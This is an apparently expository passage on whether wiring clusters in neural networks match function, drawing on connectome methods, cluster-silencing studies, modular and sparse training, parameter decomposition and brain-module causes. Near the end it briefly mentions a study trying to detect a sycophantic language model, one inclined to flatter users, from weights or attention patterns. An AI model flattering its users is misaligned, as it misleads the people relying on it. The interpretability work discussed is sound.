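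Signed modularity assumes that a negative connection marks a boundary between modules. That is reasonable in a social network where negative edges represent hostility, but inhibition is often part of how a circuit works. In the fly model, three inhibitory neurons helped determine which touch signals could activate the grooming neuron aBN1. Signed modularity would tend to exclude such neurons from the group whose activity they control. It can also give different modules for networks that compute the same function. Because the activation function tanh satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the signed modules.

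Putting signed weights directly into the ordinary modularity formula would be worse. Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, calculated when a program can find two equal communities in a random graph. Suppose each node has $K$ connections on average. If all of them have the same weight, the average number inside the node's own community must exceed the number outside by more than $\sqrt{K}$. If weights are randomly 1 or −1, with no relation to the communities and an average of $m$, their formula raises this threshold to

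$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{m}$$

With 16 connections per node and equal weights, connections inside a module must outnumber those outside by more than 4, as with 11 inside and 5 outside. If three-quarters of the weights are positive, $m$ is 0.5 and the difference must exceed 8. As the signs approach an even balance, $m$ approaches zero and no difference is large enough. Sakai and Ichikawa found nearly balanced signs in trained networks, so including the signs this way could hide modules that an unsigned graph would reveal.

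The magnitudes of edge weights can also make communities harder to detect. Radicchi and colleagues found that if weights follow an exponential distribution unrelated to the communities, the threshold for detecting those communities rises by about 41%. Adding detail to the edges improves a partition only if that detail is related to the modules.

### Edges from gradients and activity

Researchers could instead build edges from what the network does when it runs. A weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $i$ to unit $j$ could be replaced by

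$$e_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left|\,a_i\, w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\right|$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $z_j$ is the total that unit $j$ receives, the derivative is the influence of $z_j$ on a chosen output $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of inputs. The edge measures how much the signal from $i$ affects $y$ through $j$.

This removes the rescaling problem. If the weights into a unit shrink by a factor of ten and the weights out of it grow by the same factor, the changes in activity, weight and derivative cancel. In the four-node chain, all the edges are equal both before and after $h$ is rescaled, so $h$ stays with $x$. The formula also accounts for the biases, since they affect which units are active. But taking absolute values still hides cancellation, so $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ gets the same edges as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x)$.

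The new graph also depends on the chosen output and inputs. A network that recognizes both animals and vehicles could have different modules for each. Finding them separately may be more accurate than using a single partition of the weights, but the researcher must first decide which inputs belong together, and that decision could largely determine which modules are found.

A simpler option is to connect units whose activities are similar. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) clustered networks by their activations as well as their weights, both across the whole network and one layer at a time. If the edges are correlations, rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change them, because multiplying a unit's activity by a positive number leaves its correlations the same. Edges based on activity can also directly connect units in the same layer, which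 weights between neighbouring layers never do.

As with brain regions, however, a correlation between two units' activity doesn't establish that one influences the other. Both may respond to the same part of an image. Groups based on activity might still help with interpretation, but finding them wouldn't show that function can be inferred from wiring.

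## Do weight clusters match functions when everything can be measured?

When a wiring module in the worm doesn't match a function, the cause could be a synapse whose sign is unknown or a peptide signal that hasn't been mapped. Neither explanation applies to an AI network, where researchers can silence any group of units, run the network again and see what changed. In tests on image classifiers, some clusters found from the weights were far more important to the network than random groups of units. But the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group, and hardly any clusters specialized in particular kinds of image.

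### Silencing clusters in image classifiers

Hod, Filan and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 into 16 clusters and networks trained on ImageNet into 32. A cluster can span several layers, so they tested its members in each layer separately. For each of these groups, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and ran the same tests on all 20.

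One test measured importance. If a group performs a subtask that the network needs, silencing the group should reduce accuracy. The other tests measured coherence, meaning whether the units in a group respond to related things:

- The researchers silenced a group and compared the loss of accuracy across classes. A group that only helps to recognize trucks should cause a large loss for trucks and little for anything else.
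- They generated an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. A single image can do this more easily if the units respond to related features.
- They showed that image to the network and checked whether the network confidently assigned it to one class.

To combine the results, Hod and colleagues turned each group's rank among the 20 into a percentile $p_i$, with low values for the most important or coherent groups, and calculated

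$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Random groups would give an $F$ of about 0.98. A group adds about 3.7 to the sum if it beats all 19 random ones but only about 0.03 if it loses to all 19, so a few excellent groups can outweigh many poor ones. For example, $F$ would be about 1.25 if a third of the groups beat every random group and the rest lost to all of them.

The researchers therefore also reported an effect measure, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is a group's result and $\mu$ is the average for its random groups. A value above 1 means the typical group did better than random. The table gives results for clusters of the whole network, found either from the weights or from correlations between units' activity.

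| Network | Graph | Importance, $F$ | Importance, effect | Single-image coherence, $F$ | Single-image coherence, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.32 | 1.003 |
| Layered, MNIST | Correlations | 1.46 | 0.883 | 1.34 | 1.020 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.837 | 1.10 | 0.998 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Correlations | 1.73 | 1.078 | 1.09 | 0.933 |
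| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.682 | 1.46 | 0.871 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Correlations | 1.40 | 0.926 | 2.34 | 1.327 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.205 | 1.72 | 1.043 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Correlations | 1.89 | 1.129 | 1.82 | 1.066 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | Not tested | Not tested | 1.91 | 1.061 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Correlations | Not tested | Not tested | 1.87 | 1.046 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.926 | Not tested | Not tested |
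| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Correlations | 1.30 | 0.979 | Not tested | Not tested |

In all five networks tested for importance, more clusters than expected were highly important, but the averages were less impressive. In VGG-16, weight clusters had an average effect of 1.205, or about 1.5 times the damage of an average random group. In the CIFAR-10 network, the effect was 0.682, or about half the damage. A few weight clusters in that network were crucial, but most mattered less than units picked at random, possibly because the program grouped together weakly connected units that the network hardly uses.

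Clusters rarely specialized in particular classes. For both graphs and in every network, the effect measure for class-specific damage was below 1, so silencing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than silencing random units did. These results rule out a simple division into one module for trucks and another for deer, but the clusters could still have functions that help with every class, such as detecting edges.

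Single-image coherence was better than chance in four of the five networks, all but the small convolutional one. On average, clusters scored about 9% to 14% higher than random groups in the two ImageNet networks, and at most about 4% higher in the layered MNIST network. In the CIFAR-10 network, correlation clusters scored about twice as high as random groups on average, but weight clusters scored lower than random groups.

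### Do correlations find better clusters than weights?

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of graph. This is surprising, because the correlation graph uses information that the weight graph lacks. Its edges are squared rank correlations between units' total inputs over a set of images, so they reflect the biases and the signs of the weights. Yet weight clusters had the higher $F$ for importance in four of the five networks. The weak match between clusters and functions probably isn't mainly due to information missing from the weight graph.

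Clustering by correlations has its biggest advantage over clustering by weights in the CIFAR-10 network, partly because of how the test works. The test measures whether one image can excite a group's units together, which is almost guaranteed when the units were grouped because they respond to the same images. Weight clustering doesn't use those responses, so its smaller scores are in some ways better evidence that clusters match functions.

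Redundancy could also produce coherent clusters. If several units do nearly the same thing, a clustering program will probably group them, and the group will look coherent without performing any larger subtask. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't the whole explanation. Correlation clusters should be more sensitive to redundancy but didn't reliably score higher, and networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should have less redundancy, often scored well too. The second argument is hard to assess because those networks' published results are identical to the last digit in the silencing and image tests. One set was probably copied by mistake.

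The one clear match between weight clusters and functions is in networks trained to add two digits shown side by side. Almost every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of units were less selective. But first-layer units connect directly to pixels, whose positions are known, and deeper clusters have no such labels.

Hod and colleagues recommend using their method to screen for groups that deserve closer study, since it can't identify the subtask a group performs or how groups work together. It also never tests a whole cluster that spans several layers, although a subtask may well require several layers. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) combined these functional tests with tests of whether the graph has modules. They concluded that image classifiers are "often highly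 clusterable and locally specialized", a stronger claim than the 2021 averages justify.

Even perfect measurements of activity don't produce a single correct set of functional modules. *Clustering units in neural networks* grouped units using two types of method, one based on what the units respond to and the other on what they affect later in the network. Methods of the same type usually produced similar clusters, but the clusters from the two types had little in common. Two units can respond to the same feature but have different effects later in the network, so a researcher has to decide which kind of function the modules should match.

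### Training modules into a network

If ordinary training doesn't produce clear modules, researchers can try to force it to. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the units on both sides of a layer's weight matrix $W$ into $k$ groups and measured the share of squared weight inside the groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

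With groups of equal size, a random network scores about $1/k$. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the best division they found into two groups scored only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random network. They then trained networks to maximize $C$ as well as perform the task, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_u C_u$$

where $u$ runs over the chosen weight matrices and $\lambda$ sets how much modularity counts. They fixed the groups in advance as equal blocks of neighbouring units, because careful clustering beforehand gave no lasting benefit. Training therefore didn't uncover modules that were already there. It moved the connections to fit an arbitrary division.

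This worked well as engineering. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers perfectly in modular (clock) arithmetic with every component completely divided into modules. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the researchers made the layers between the attention heads considerably more modular without losing performance.

The researchers silenced one module at a time to see whether the network needed it, and silenced all the others to see what it could do alone. In a CIFAR-10 network, one module was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. In the modular GPT-2, one or two of the four modules were enough for most correct predictions, while an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same text often needed three or four.

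Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, had already claimed that such modules learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for CIFAR-10 classes, and they repeated this in the first 2025 version. In the latest version, renamed *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, they no longer make the full claim, reporting instead that modular networks form smaller circuits but are no more specialized by task than ordinary ones.

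The earlier observations can still be correct. A module might work well alone because it does a little of everything, which would make it independent but not specialized. If someone divided an ordinary network into four arbitrary groups, one of them might also matter most for trucks.

The result on circuit size is more robust, but it may partly reflect that modular networks have fewer connections. Golechha and colleagues removed connections from CIFAR-10 networks one by one if they didn't contribute to recognizing a class. The circuits that remained were on average 61.25% larger in ordinary networks than in modular ones. But a layer divided completely into four equal modules keeps only a quarter of its original connections, so there is less for any circuit to include, though smaller circuits are easier to study whatever the reason.

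This is better evidence about the inference gap than any clustering of an ordinary network, because the researchers built the modules and knew where the boundaries were, yet the functions still didn't match them. Boundaries can match functions better when they are part of the network's design. *Branch Specialization* reports that when vision networks have layers split into parallel branches, related functions tend to gather in the same branch, with AlexNet as an early example. It also reports signs of similar structure in networks without branches.

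### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience methods on a system whose wiring was fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, down to its individual transistors. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviors, then analyzed its connections, recorded its activity and silenced its transistors one at a time. Engineers know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. They concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but didn't produce a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

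In the silencing experiment, some transistors were essential for only one of the three games. They probably help with some simple operation that the other two games happened not to need. Calling them the transistors for that game would be a mistake, because the chip has no parts devoted to particular games.

The objection that a brain isn't much like this chip is fair. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, and games differ mostly in their software, so they were a poor choice of behavior for finding the chip's functions. A neuroscientist could have chosen better experiments, such as having the chip do simple arithmetic. Neurons come in many types with different properties, while transistors are nearly interchangeable, so anatomy may be a better guide to function in a brain than in the chip.

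These objections weaken the conclusion about neuroscience more than the warning about inference. Researchers can measure everything in an AI network, as they can in the chip, but learning shaped the network, as it does a brain. The network's functions are in its weights rather than in a separate program, which should make weight clusters more informative than transistor clusters. But a cluster whose removal affects only the network's performance on trucks could still be like the transistors that matter for one game, performing a general operation that the network happens to need for trucks.

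### More features than units

One reason why clusters of units may not match functions is superposition. For example, a layer with two units can store three features if each feature is a direction in the plane of their two values, 120 degrees from the others:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

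To read feature $j$, the network multiplies the two values by the entries of $v_j$, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three totals are $1$, $-1/2$ and $-1/2$, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together, because if features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, each reads as only one half.

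Suppose that before reading the features, the network copies each unit's value to one unit in the next layer. The weight graph of this copying step consists of two separate pairs of units, so its n-cut is zero, the best possible score. But neither module corresponds to a feature. The first module takes part in all three features, and features 2 and 3 each need both modules. Silencing the second module leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. The graph includes every connection in this step, but its nodes are individual units, which are the wrong elements for finding these features.

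Using features as nodes creates another problem. The connection from feature $i$ in the first layer to feature $j$ in the second has a weight of $v_i \cdot v_j$, which is 1 when the features are the same and $-1/2$ when they are different. Three of the nine connections copy the features. The other six are interference weights, which exist only because the features share units, and ReLU removes their effect when only one feature is present. In a graph of absolute weights, these six connections have half of the total weight. If each feature and its copy form a group, half of the group's edge weight goes to other groups, although the features are unrelated.

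Interference weights are much harder to identify in real networks because nobody knows all the features in advance. Weighting connections by how often features are active together helps, but Ameisen and colleagues' version of this method could also delete real inhibition.

Golechha and colleagues argue that modular training should help with superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer can grow exponentially with its number of units. If a layer with $n$ units has $k$ separate modules with $n_1, \dots, n_k$ units, they replace a count of roughly $e^{n}$ features with

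$$e^{n_1} + \dots + e^{n_k}$$

which is exponentially smaller. However, this counts only features that stay within one module. The copying example has a perfectly modular weight matrix, but two of its three features still spread over both modules. Modular weights restrict where signals can travel during one step without forcing the network to represent each feature in one place.

Individual units can still be useful despite superposition. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues on subject-verb agreement. In that work, circuits made of a language model's own units were as sparse and faithful as circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to find features). Whether units are the wrong nodes may therefore depend on the task.

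### Dividing the weights instead of the units

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights themselves, and a single unit can belong to several parts. In one version of the method, each part of a weight matrix is a rank-1 component, which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c\, v_c^{T}$$

The component measures how much of $v_c$ is present in the input and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output.

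A matrix can be split into such components in infinitely many ways. The copying matrix from the example is the sum of two components, one for each unit, but it also equals $\frac{2}{3}(v_1v_1^T + v_2v_2^T + v_3v_3^T)$, which has one component for each feature. Requiring the components to add up to the weights is therefore not enough to identify the mechanisms.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the methods also require that only a few components matter for any one input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimates how much each component contributes, keeps only the top few active, and favors simple components. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses rank-1 components and trains a function to predict each one's causal importance for a given input. Removing a component with importance near zero should not change the output much.

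Even in the copying example, a researcher applying the extra requirement has to decide how much error to tolerate in exchange for a simpler account. When only feature 1 is present, keeping just that feature's component gives an output in the right direction but at two-thirds of the correct size. The other two components supply the remaining third.

The method now works on a small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-1 components. Only about 10,000 of these had an average causal importance above one in a million. Rebuilding the matrices exactly could take up to 18,432 rank-1 components, so much of what they contain may have little effect on the output. Ten thousand components are still far too many for a person to inspect one by one, and the leading language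 models are thousands of times larger than this one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a version based on the network's activations that is intended to scale better.

A decomposition like this is closer to a list of candidate mechanisms than to a partition into modules. Many components may work together on one task, and a researcher would still have to find out which ones do. The researcher could cluster a graph whose nodes are components, but those clusters would need the same functional tests as clusters of units.

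### Networks with very few weights

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar prediction error. Silencing the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

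This reduction in circuit size is much larger than the one from training image networks to be modular. The two figures come from different networks, tasks and definitions of size, so we shouldn't compare them too closely. But zeroing most weights without specifying groups may produce readable circuits more effectively than enforcing modules chosen in advance.

Some of the remaining weights make sense individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights in a sparse model trained on computer code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the researchers' checks, far more than in the dense models. However, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so sparse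 models may have interpretable weights without having separate modules.

Forcing weights to zero makes a model somewhat worse at language, and results about a sparse model don't necessarily apply to the dense models that people use. The researchers who trained the sparse transformers have tried to connect the two with bridges, which are linear maps that translate between the activity of a dense model and a sparse one trained alongside it. They train the pair so that a mixture of dense and sparse layers still predicts text well. If the translation is accurate, a circuit in the sparse model could help explain the dense one, though the two might compute the same result in different ways.

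### Has anyone tested weight clusters in a large language model?

Nobody seems to have published a study that clusters the weights of a large language model and then tests what the clusters do. Golechha and colleagues clustered Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards, and found the clusters about as entangled as those in the image network, but that result describes the graph, not what the clusters do. Their functional tests on GPT-2 used groups chosen in advance. They also mention an earlier method, MoEfication, which sorts the units of a trained language model into groups and runs only some of the groups for each input. This can save computation, but a group that is useful for some inputs doesn't necessarily perform an identifiable subtask.

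The closest attempt at the right scale, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, uses a graph of units' shared influence on predictions instead of a weight graph. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and used gradients to estimate which units influenced each prediction. They connected units that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts and searched the resulting graph for communities at several resolution settings. They then tested on new prompts whether the communities were necessary, meaning that silencing them substantially changed the model's next-token predictions, and whether they were sufficient within a subset of layers.

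This method can find recurring groups without anyone specifying a function first, which is what researchers wanted from connectome modules. But it relies on ten million observations of the model running, so its success wouldn't show that wiring reveals function. A useful direct comparison would be to cluster the same Llama model by its weights, match the clusters to the communities in size and layer, and run the same silencing tests on both, with random groups as a control.

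### Can a language model read the weights directly?

A good enough reader of weights might not need clusters. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Takehi and colleagues recently reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game it had learned to play. However, they explained in the prompt what each of the network's inputs represented.

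Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, and asked what the networks had learned. Claude couldn't run the networks or use tools. It was good at local calculations. For one network, it correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps. For another, trained on CIFAR-10, it found a pattern of signs in the last layer that separates the outputs for vehicles from those for animals.

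Claude was much worse at identifying what the outputs meant. It also said that three networks trained on pictures of fast food were trained on CIFAR-10, and mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a network trained on animal photos. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found the division between vehicles and animals, but every class name it guessed was wrong because it assumed the usual order. Even after he scrambled the weights within each array, which reduced accuracy to 7.78%, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10.

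These are mostly single runs with one model, and access to tools might have changed the outcome. They also don't refute Takehi and colleagues, who used another model and different networks. But the rearranged outputs show a limit that better reading of the weights can't fully remove. A network's outputs are numbered arbitrarily, so a reader can't recover an output's name from its number and has to work out from the weights what kind of image would activate it. Takehi and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tried to get their model to identify which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter its users. It failed with the weights alone but succeeded when given access to the two models' attention patterns.

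## Which causes of brain modules are absent from AI networks?

In the worm, the wiring module that most clearly matches a function is the pharynx, which is also a separate organ. Its neurons are close together and serve the same function, and either fact could explain why they form a module. An AI network has no organs, and its units have no physical location. Some causes of brain modules are therefore absent from AI networks, so the successes of connectome modularity may not carry over.

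### Modules from distance alone

A long axon takes up space, uses energy and delays signals, so neurons mostly connect to others nearby. Salova and Kovács (2024), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, analyzed maps of parts of a fly brain, a mouse brain and a human brain. In all three, the chance of a connection fell roughly exponentially with distance. They estimate that two mouse neurons 0.2 millimetres apart are about 20 times less likely to connect than two that are 0.05 millimetres apart. When they shuffled the neurons' positions and kept the connections, the total wiring became about twice as long in the fly, three times as long in the mouse and more than six times as long in the human sample.

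Short connections are enough to produce a high modularity score. The chain of 200 nodes described earlier scored about 0.83, although it contains no real groups. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2016) compared six artificial networks with the same density of connections. A regular lattice and a network wired purely by distance both scored higher than networks built with two or four real modules. Only the network with eight modules scored higher than both.

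Neurons can also form groups when they have no task to divide among them. *Self-organization of in vitro neuronal assemblies drives to complex network topology* recorded neurons growing in a dish and found an average of about five modules between days 12 and 33. The study inferred these networks from the neurons' activity, so they are only indirect evidence about synapses.

### Testing for the effect of distance

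In the usual null model, the expected number of edges between two nodes depends only on their degrees. Betzel and colleagues replaced it with a probability that depends on distance:

$$P_{ij} = \min\left(1,\ \alpha e^{-\beta D_{ij}}\right)$$

$D_{ij}$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$, $\beta$ sets how quickly connections become rarer with distance, and $\alpha$ sets how common they are overall. The researchers chose the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that gave the right total number of connections and made the real network as probable as possible. Under this null model, a long edge adds much more to the modularity score than an edge between nearby nodes.

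They applied both null models to scans of 30 adult brains. The scans trace bundles of fibres between 1,014 regions but don't show individual synapses. The usual null model gave four modules of 193 to 280 regions each. The spatial one gave 82, of which 64 had fewer than ten regions. Only 31 of the 82 were statistically significant, but these covered 731 of the 1,014 regions. Many of the 82 spanned both hemispheres and overlapped with systems known from brain activity more than expected by chance. Distance therefore strongly affects which modules a program finds, but it doesn't explain all the modules in the human brain.

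The change from four modules to 82 overstates the effect of distance, because Betzel and colleagues also used a different resolution setting for each null model. They chose the setting at which repeated runs agreed best, which was 1 for the usual model and 2.6 for the spatial one. Raising the setting to 2.1 in the usual model increased the number of modules from four to 18.

The spatial model also ignores differences in degree. One neuron in the mouse map has 881 partners, about ten times as many as Salova and Kovács would expect the best-connected neuron to have based on distance alone. If a null model leaves out such hubs, a group of them can look like a module because its members connect to almost everything. This may partly explain why Betzel and colleagues' spatial modules tended to group hubs together. A stricter test would use a null model like the one Salova and Kovács built, which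 preserves both the neurons' degrees and the total length of wiring.

Wiring distance explains some brain modules better than others. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* built artificial networks with the lowest possible wiring cost and compared their modules with those of real connectomes. The match was 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, where 1 means identical partitions, while the study's benchmark models reached 0.84 for both. Modules at the edge of the brain, such as the fly's optic lobe, matched best, and intertwined central modules matched worst. According to *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints*, wiring cost largely determines the modules of the macaque cortex, but a model of the worm must combine low wiring cost with short communication paths to reproduce the worm's strong modularity.

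A module predicted by distance may still have a function. Evolution may have placed neurons close together because they work together, in which case a null model that removes the effect of distance would also remove a functional module. A distance-preserving null model can therefore show that a module needs an explanation beyond distance, but it can't show that the modules that distance predicts are meaningless. Brains also don't minimize wiring length. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* found that nervous systems and computer circuits could have had shorter wiring, but only with a simpler pattern of connections.

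### Evolution, development and cell types

Biologists have proposed several reasons why evolution might favor modules. According to Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, the leading explanation is that environments keep changing but pose problems made of the same parts, so animals benefit from being able to recombine their solutions. They also mention gene duplication, which may tend to create modular structures, and selection for robustness. Ordinary training starts an AI network from random weights, so the network inherits no wiring from ancestors that faced such problems.

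Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) suggest in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that evolution slowly discovers the modular structure of problems and that development then builds it into each brain, often before birth or soon after. The animal can reuse these circuits for new tasks throughout its life. In their experiments, the number of examples a network needed to discover modules grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. If covering the range of one input takes ten examples, covering every combination takes about $10^4$ examples for four inputs and $10^8$ for eight, and evolution has had a great deal of time to go through that many.

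Development also produces many copies of the same cell type. The model of the fly's motion-detecting system described earlier has about 700 neurons of each type. Neurons of one type tend to connect to similar cells, which helps explain why the left and right members of a pair in the worm often shared a wiring group. Some of these groups may therefore reflect repeated cells as much as a division of labor.

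The units in an ordinary layer of an AI network each learn their own weights, and nothing marks two of them as the same type. They also have no fixed position. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) points out that swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the network's function nor the usual training penalties. A neuroscientist can use a cell's position and type to find its counterpart in another animal, but unit 12 in one trained network need not have anything in common with unit 12 in another.

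### Evolving networks with a connection cost

Clune and colleagues tested whether penalizing connections could produce modules even if modularity itself gave no advantage. They simulated the evolution of tiny networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and output whether both halves contained a target pattern. In one version, selection favored only accuracy. In the other, it also favored shorter connections, though length counted only a quarter of the time. They ran each version 50 times for 25,000 generations.

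The median modularity was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network into two groups separated the left inputs from the right in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. When the question changed from whether both halves contained a target to whether either did, networks that had evolved with the cost adapted in a median of three generations, compared with 65 for the others.

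The modules often matched separate functions here, but the task had two obvious halves. Clune and colleagues also tested a task that required information from all eight pixels: deciding whether any four of them were on. The connection cost still increased modularity, though to a lower level. Even among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, regardless of performance. A connection cost can therefore create modules whether or not they have separate functions.

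The experiment also helps explain why training for accuracy alone may not produce modules. A search across different levels of connection cost and modularity found many accurate networks that weren't modular, so selecting for accuracy did little to favor modular ones. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that networks evolved a hierarchy of modules with a connection cost but not without one, even when the task was hierarchical.

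### Giving artificial units a position

Liu and colleagues brought a similar cost into ordinary training. They gave every unit a position and penalized each weight according to its size and length. Leaving out a similar penalty on the biases, training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two units and $\lambda$ sets how much the cost matters. From time to time the program also swapped units within a layer if this shortened the connections. If every distance were the same, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. In one comparison, the L1 penalty alone made the network sparse but not modular.

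When the network had to calculate two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two parallel modules, one for each formula. For addition in clock arithmetic, it developed three parallel modules, and removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but each module probably supplies only part of the evidence, because if each could find the answer by itself, the remaining two should usually still get it right. Either way, the three wiring modules don't correspond to three separate subtasks.

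The penalty reduced MNIST accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but it increased the error on one of the formula tasks about tenfold. All the tasks were small, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scales.

*Paying the price for reach* (2025) notes that standard recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, also leave out physical space and wiring costs. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) added both in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*. A seminar abstract on World Wide reports that their networks became modular and that units with similar functions ended up near one another. But it also reports a mixed-selective code, meaning that single units responded to combinations of variables rather than having one job each.

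Researchers have to invent the units' positions in such experiments, whereas neuroscientists can measure where each neuron is. Liu and colleagues spaced the units of each layer evenly along a line, while *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* placed 131 units at random around a circle. Different layouts could lead to different modules.

### Noise that grows with activity

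Neurons fire irregularly, and the variability usually increases with their firing rate. Qian and colleagues added noise of this kind to a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, which had to calculate four unrelated functions, each from its own input. The variance of the noise in a unit with activity $h$ was proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise was the same size for every unit, and the network mixed the four inputs. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, its connections separated into four modules, one for each function.

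The explanation comes from the error that the noise adds to the output. For one hidden layer, this error is proportional to

$$\sum_{k,j} w_{kj}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$. With $\alpha = 0$, the activities disappear and only the L2 penalty on the weights remains. A network can mix its signals in one layer and separate them in the next without increasing that penalty. When the noise depends on activity, mixing can become costly. The activation function matters too, because a purely linear network with $\alpha = 2$ stayed unmodular, and functions that level off at high inputs gave weaker modules. Training with a penalty based on this formula, and no noise, also produced the four modules.

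Dropout has a similar effect, because silencing a very active unit causes a larger change than silencing a quiet one. Qian and colleagues also got modular connections with dropout. This may help explain why Filan and colleagues' image classifiers were often more clusterable when trained with dropout. It also means that some ordinary AI networks are subject to a weak version of this biological pressure.

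Another test strengthened the evidence that wiring matched function, because the modules evidently followed the steps of the calculation and not just the list of inputs. When the task mixed two of the inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the mixing came after the functions, the four modules remained separate until the last layer.

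Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that function follows wiring, but the researchers designed its task to have independent parts. More noise produced clearer modules but also larger errors. Nobody has a list of the independent parts of language, and if there are many, the exponential growth in the number of examples needed could be a serious obstacle.

### Modules from the architecture

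AI networks have their own sources of modules without separate functions. Layers are the simplest. Suppose a network has 12 layers of equal size, with every unit connected to all units in the neighbouring layers by equal weights. If each group contains four consecutive layers, nine of the 11 sets of connections lie inside groups, and the modularity is

$$Q = \frac{9}{11} - \frac{7^2 + 8^2 + 7^2}{22^2} \approx 0.48$$

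This is within the usual range for networks with strong communities, although the network has learned nothing. Filan and colleagues shuffled weights within each layer, which keeps this structure in the null model, much as Betzel and colleagues' null model keeps the effect of distance.

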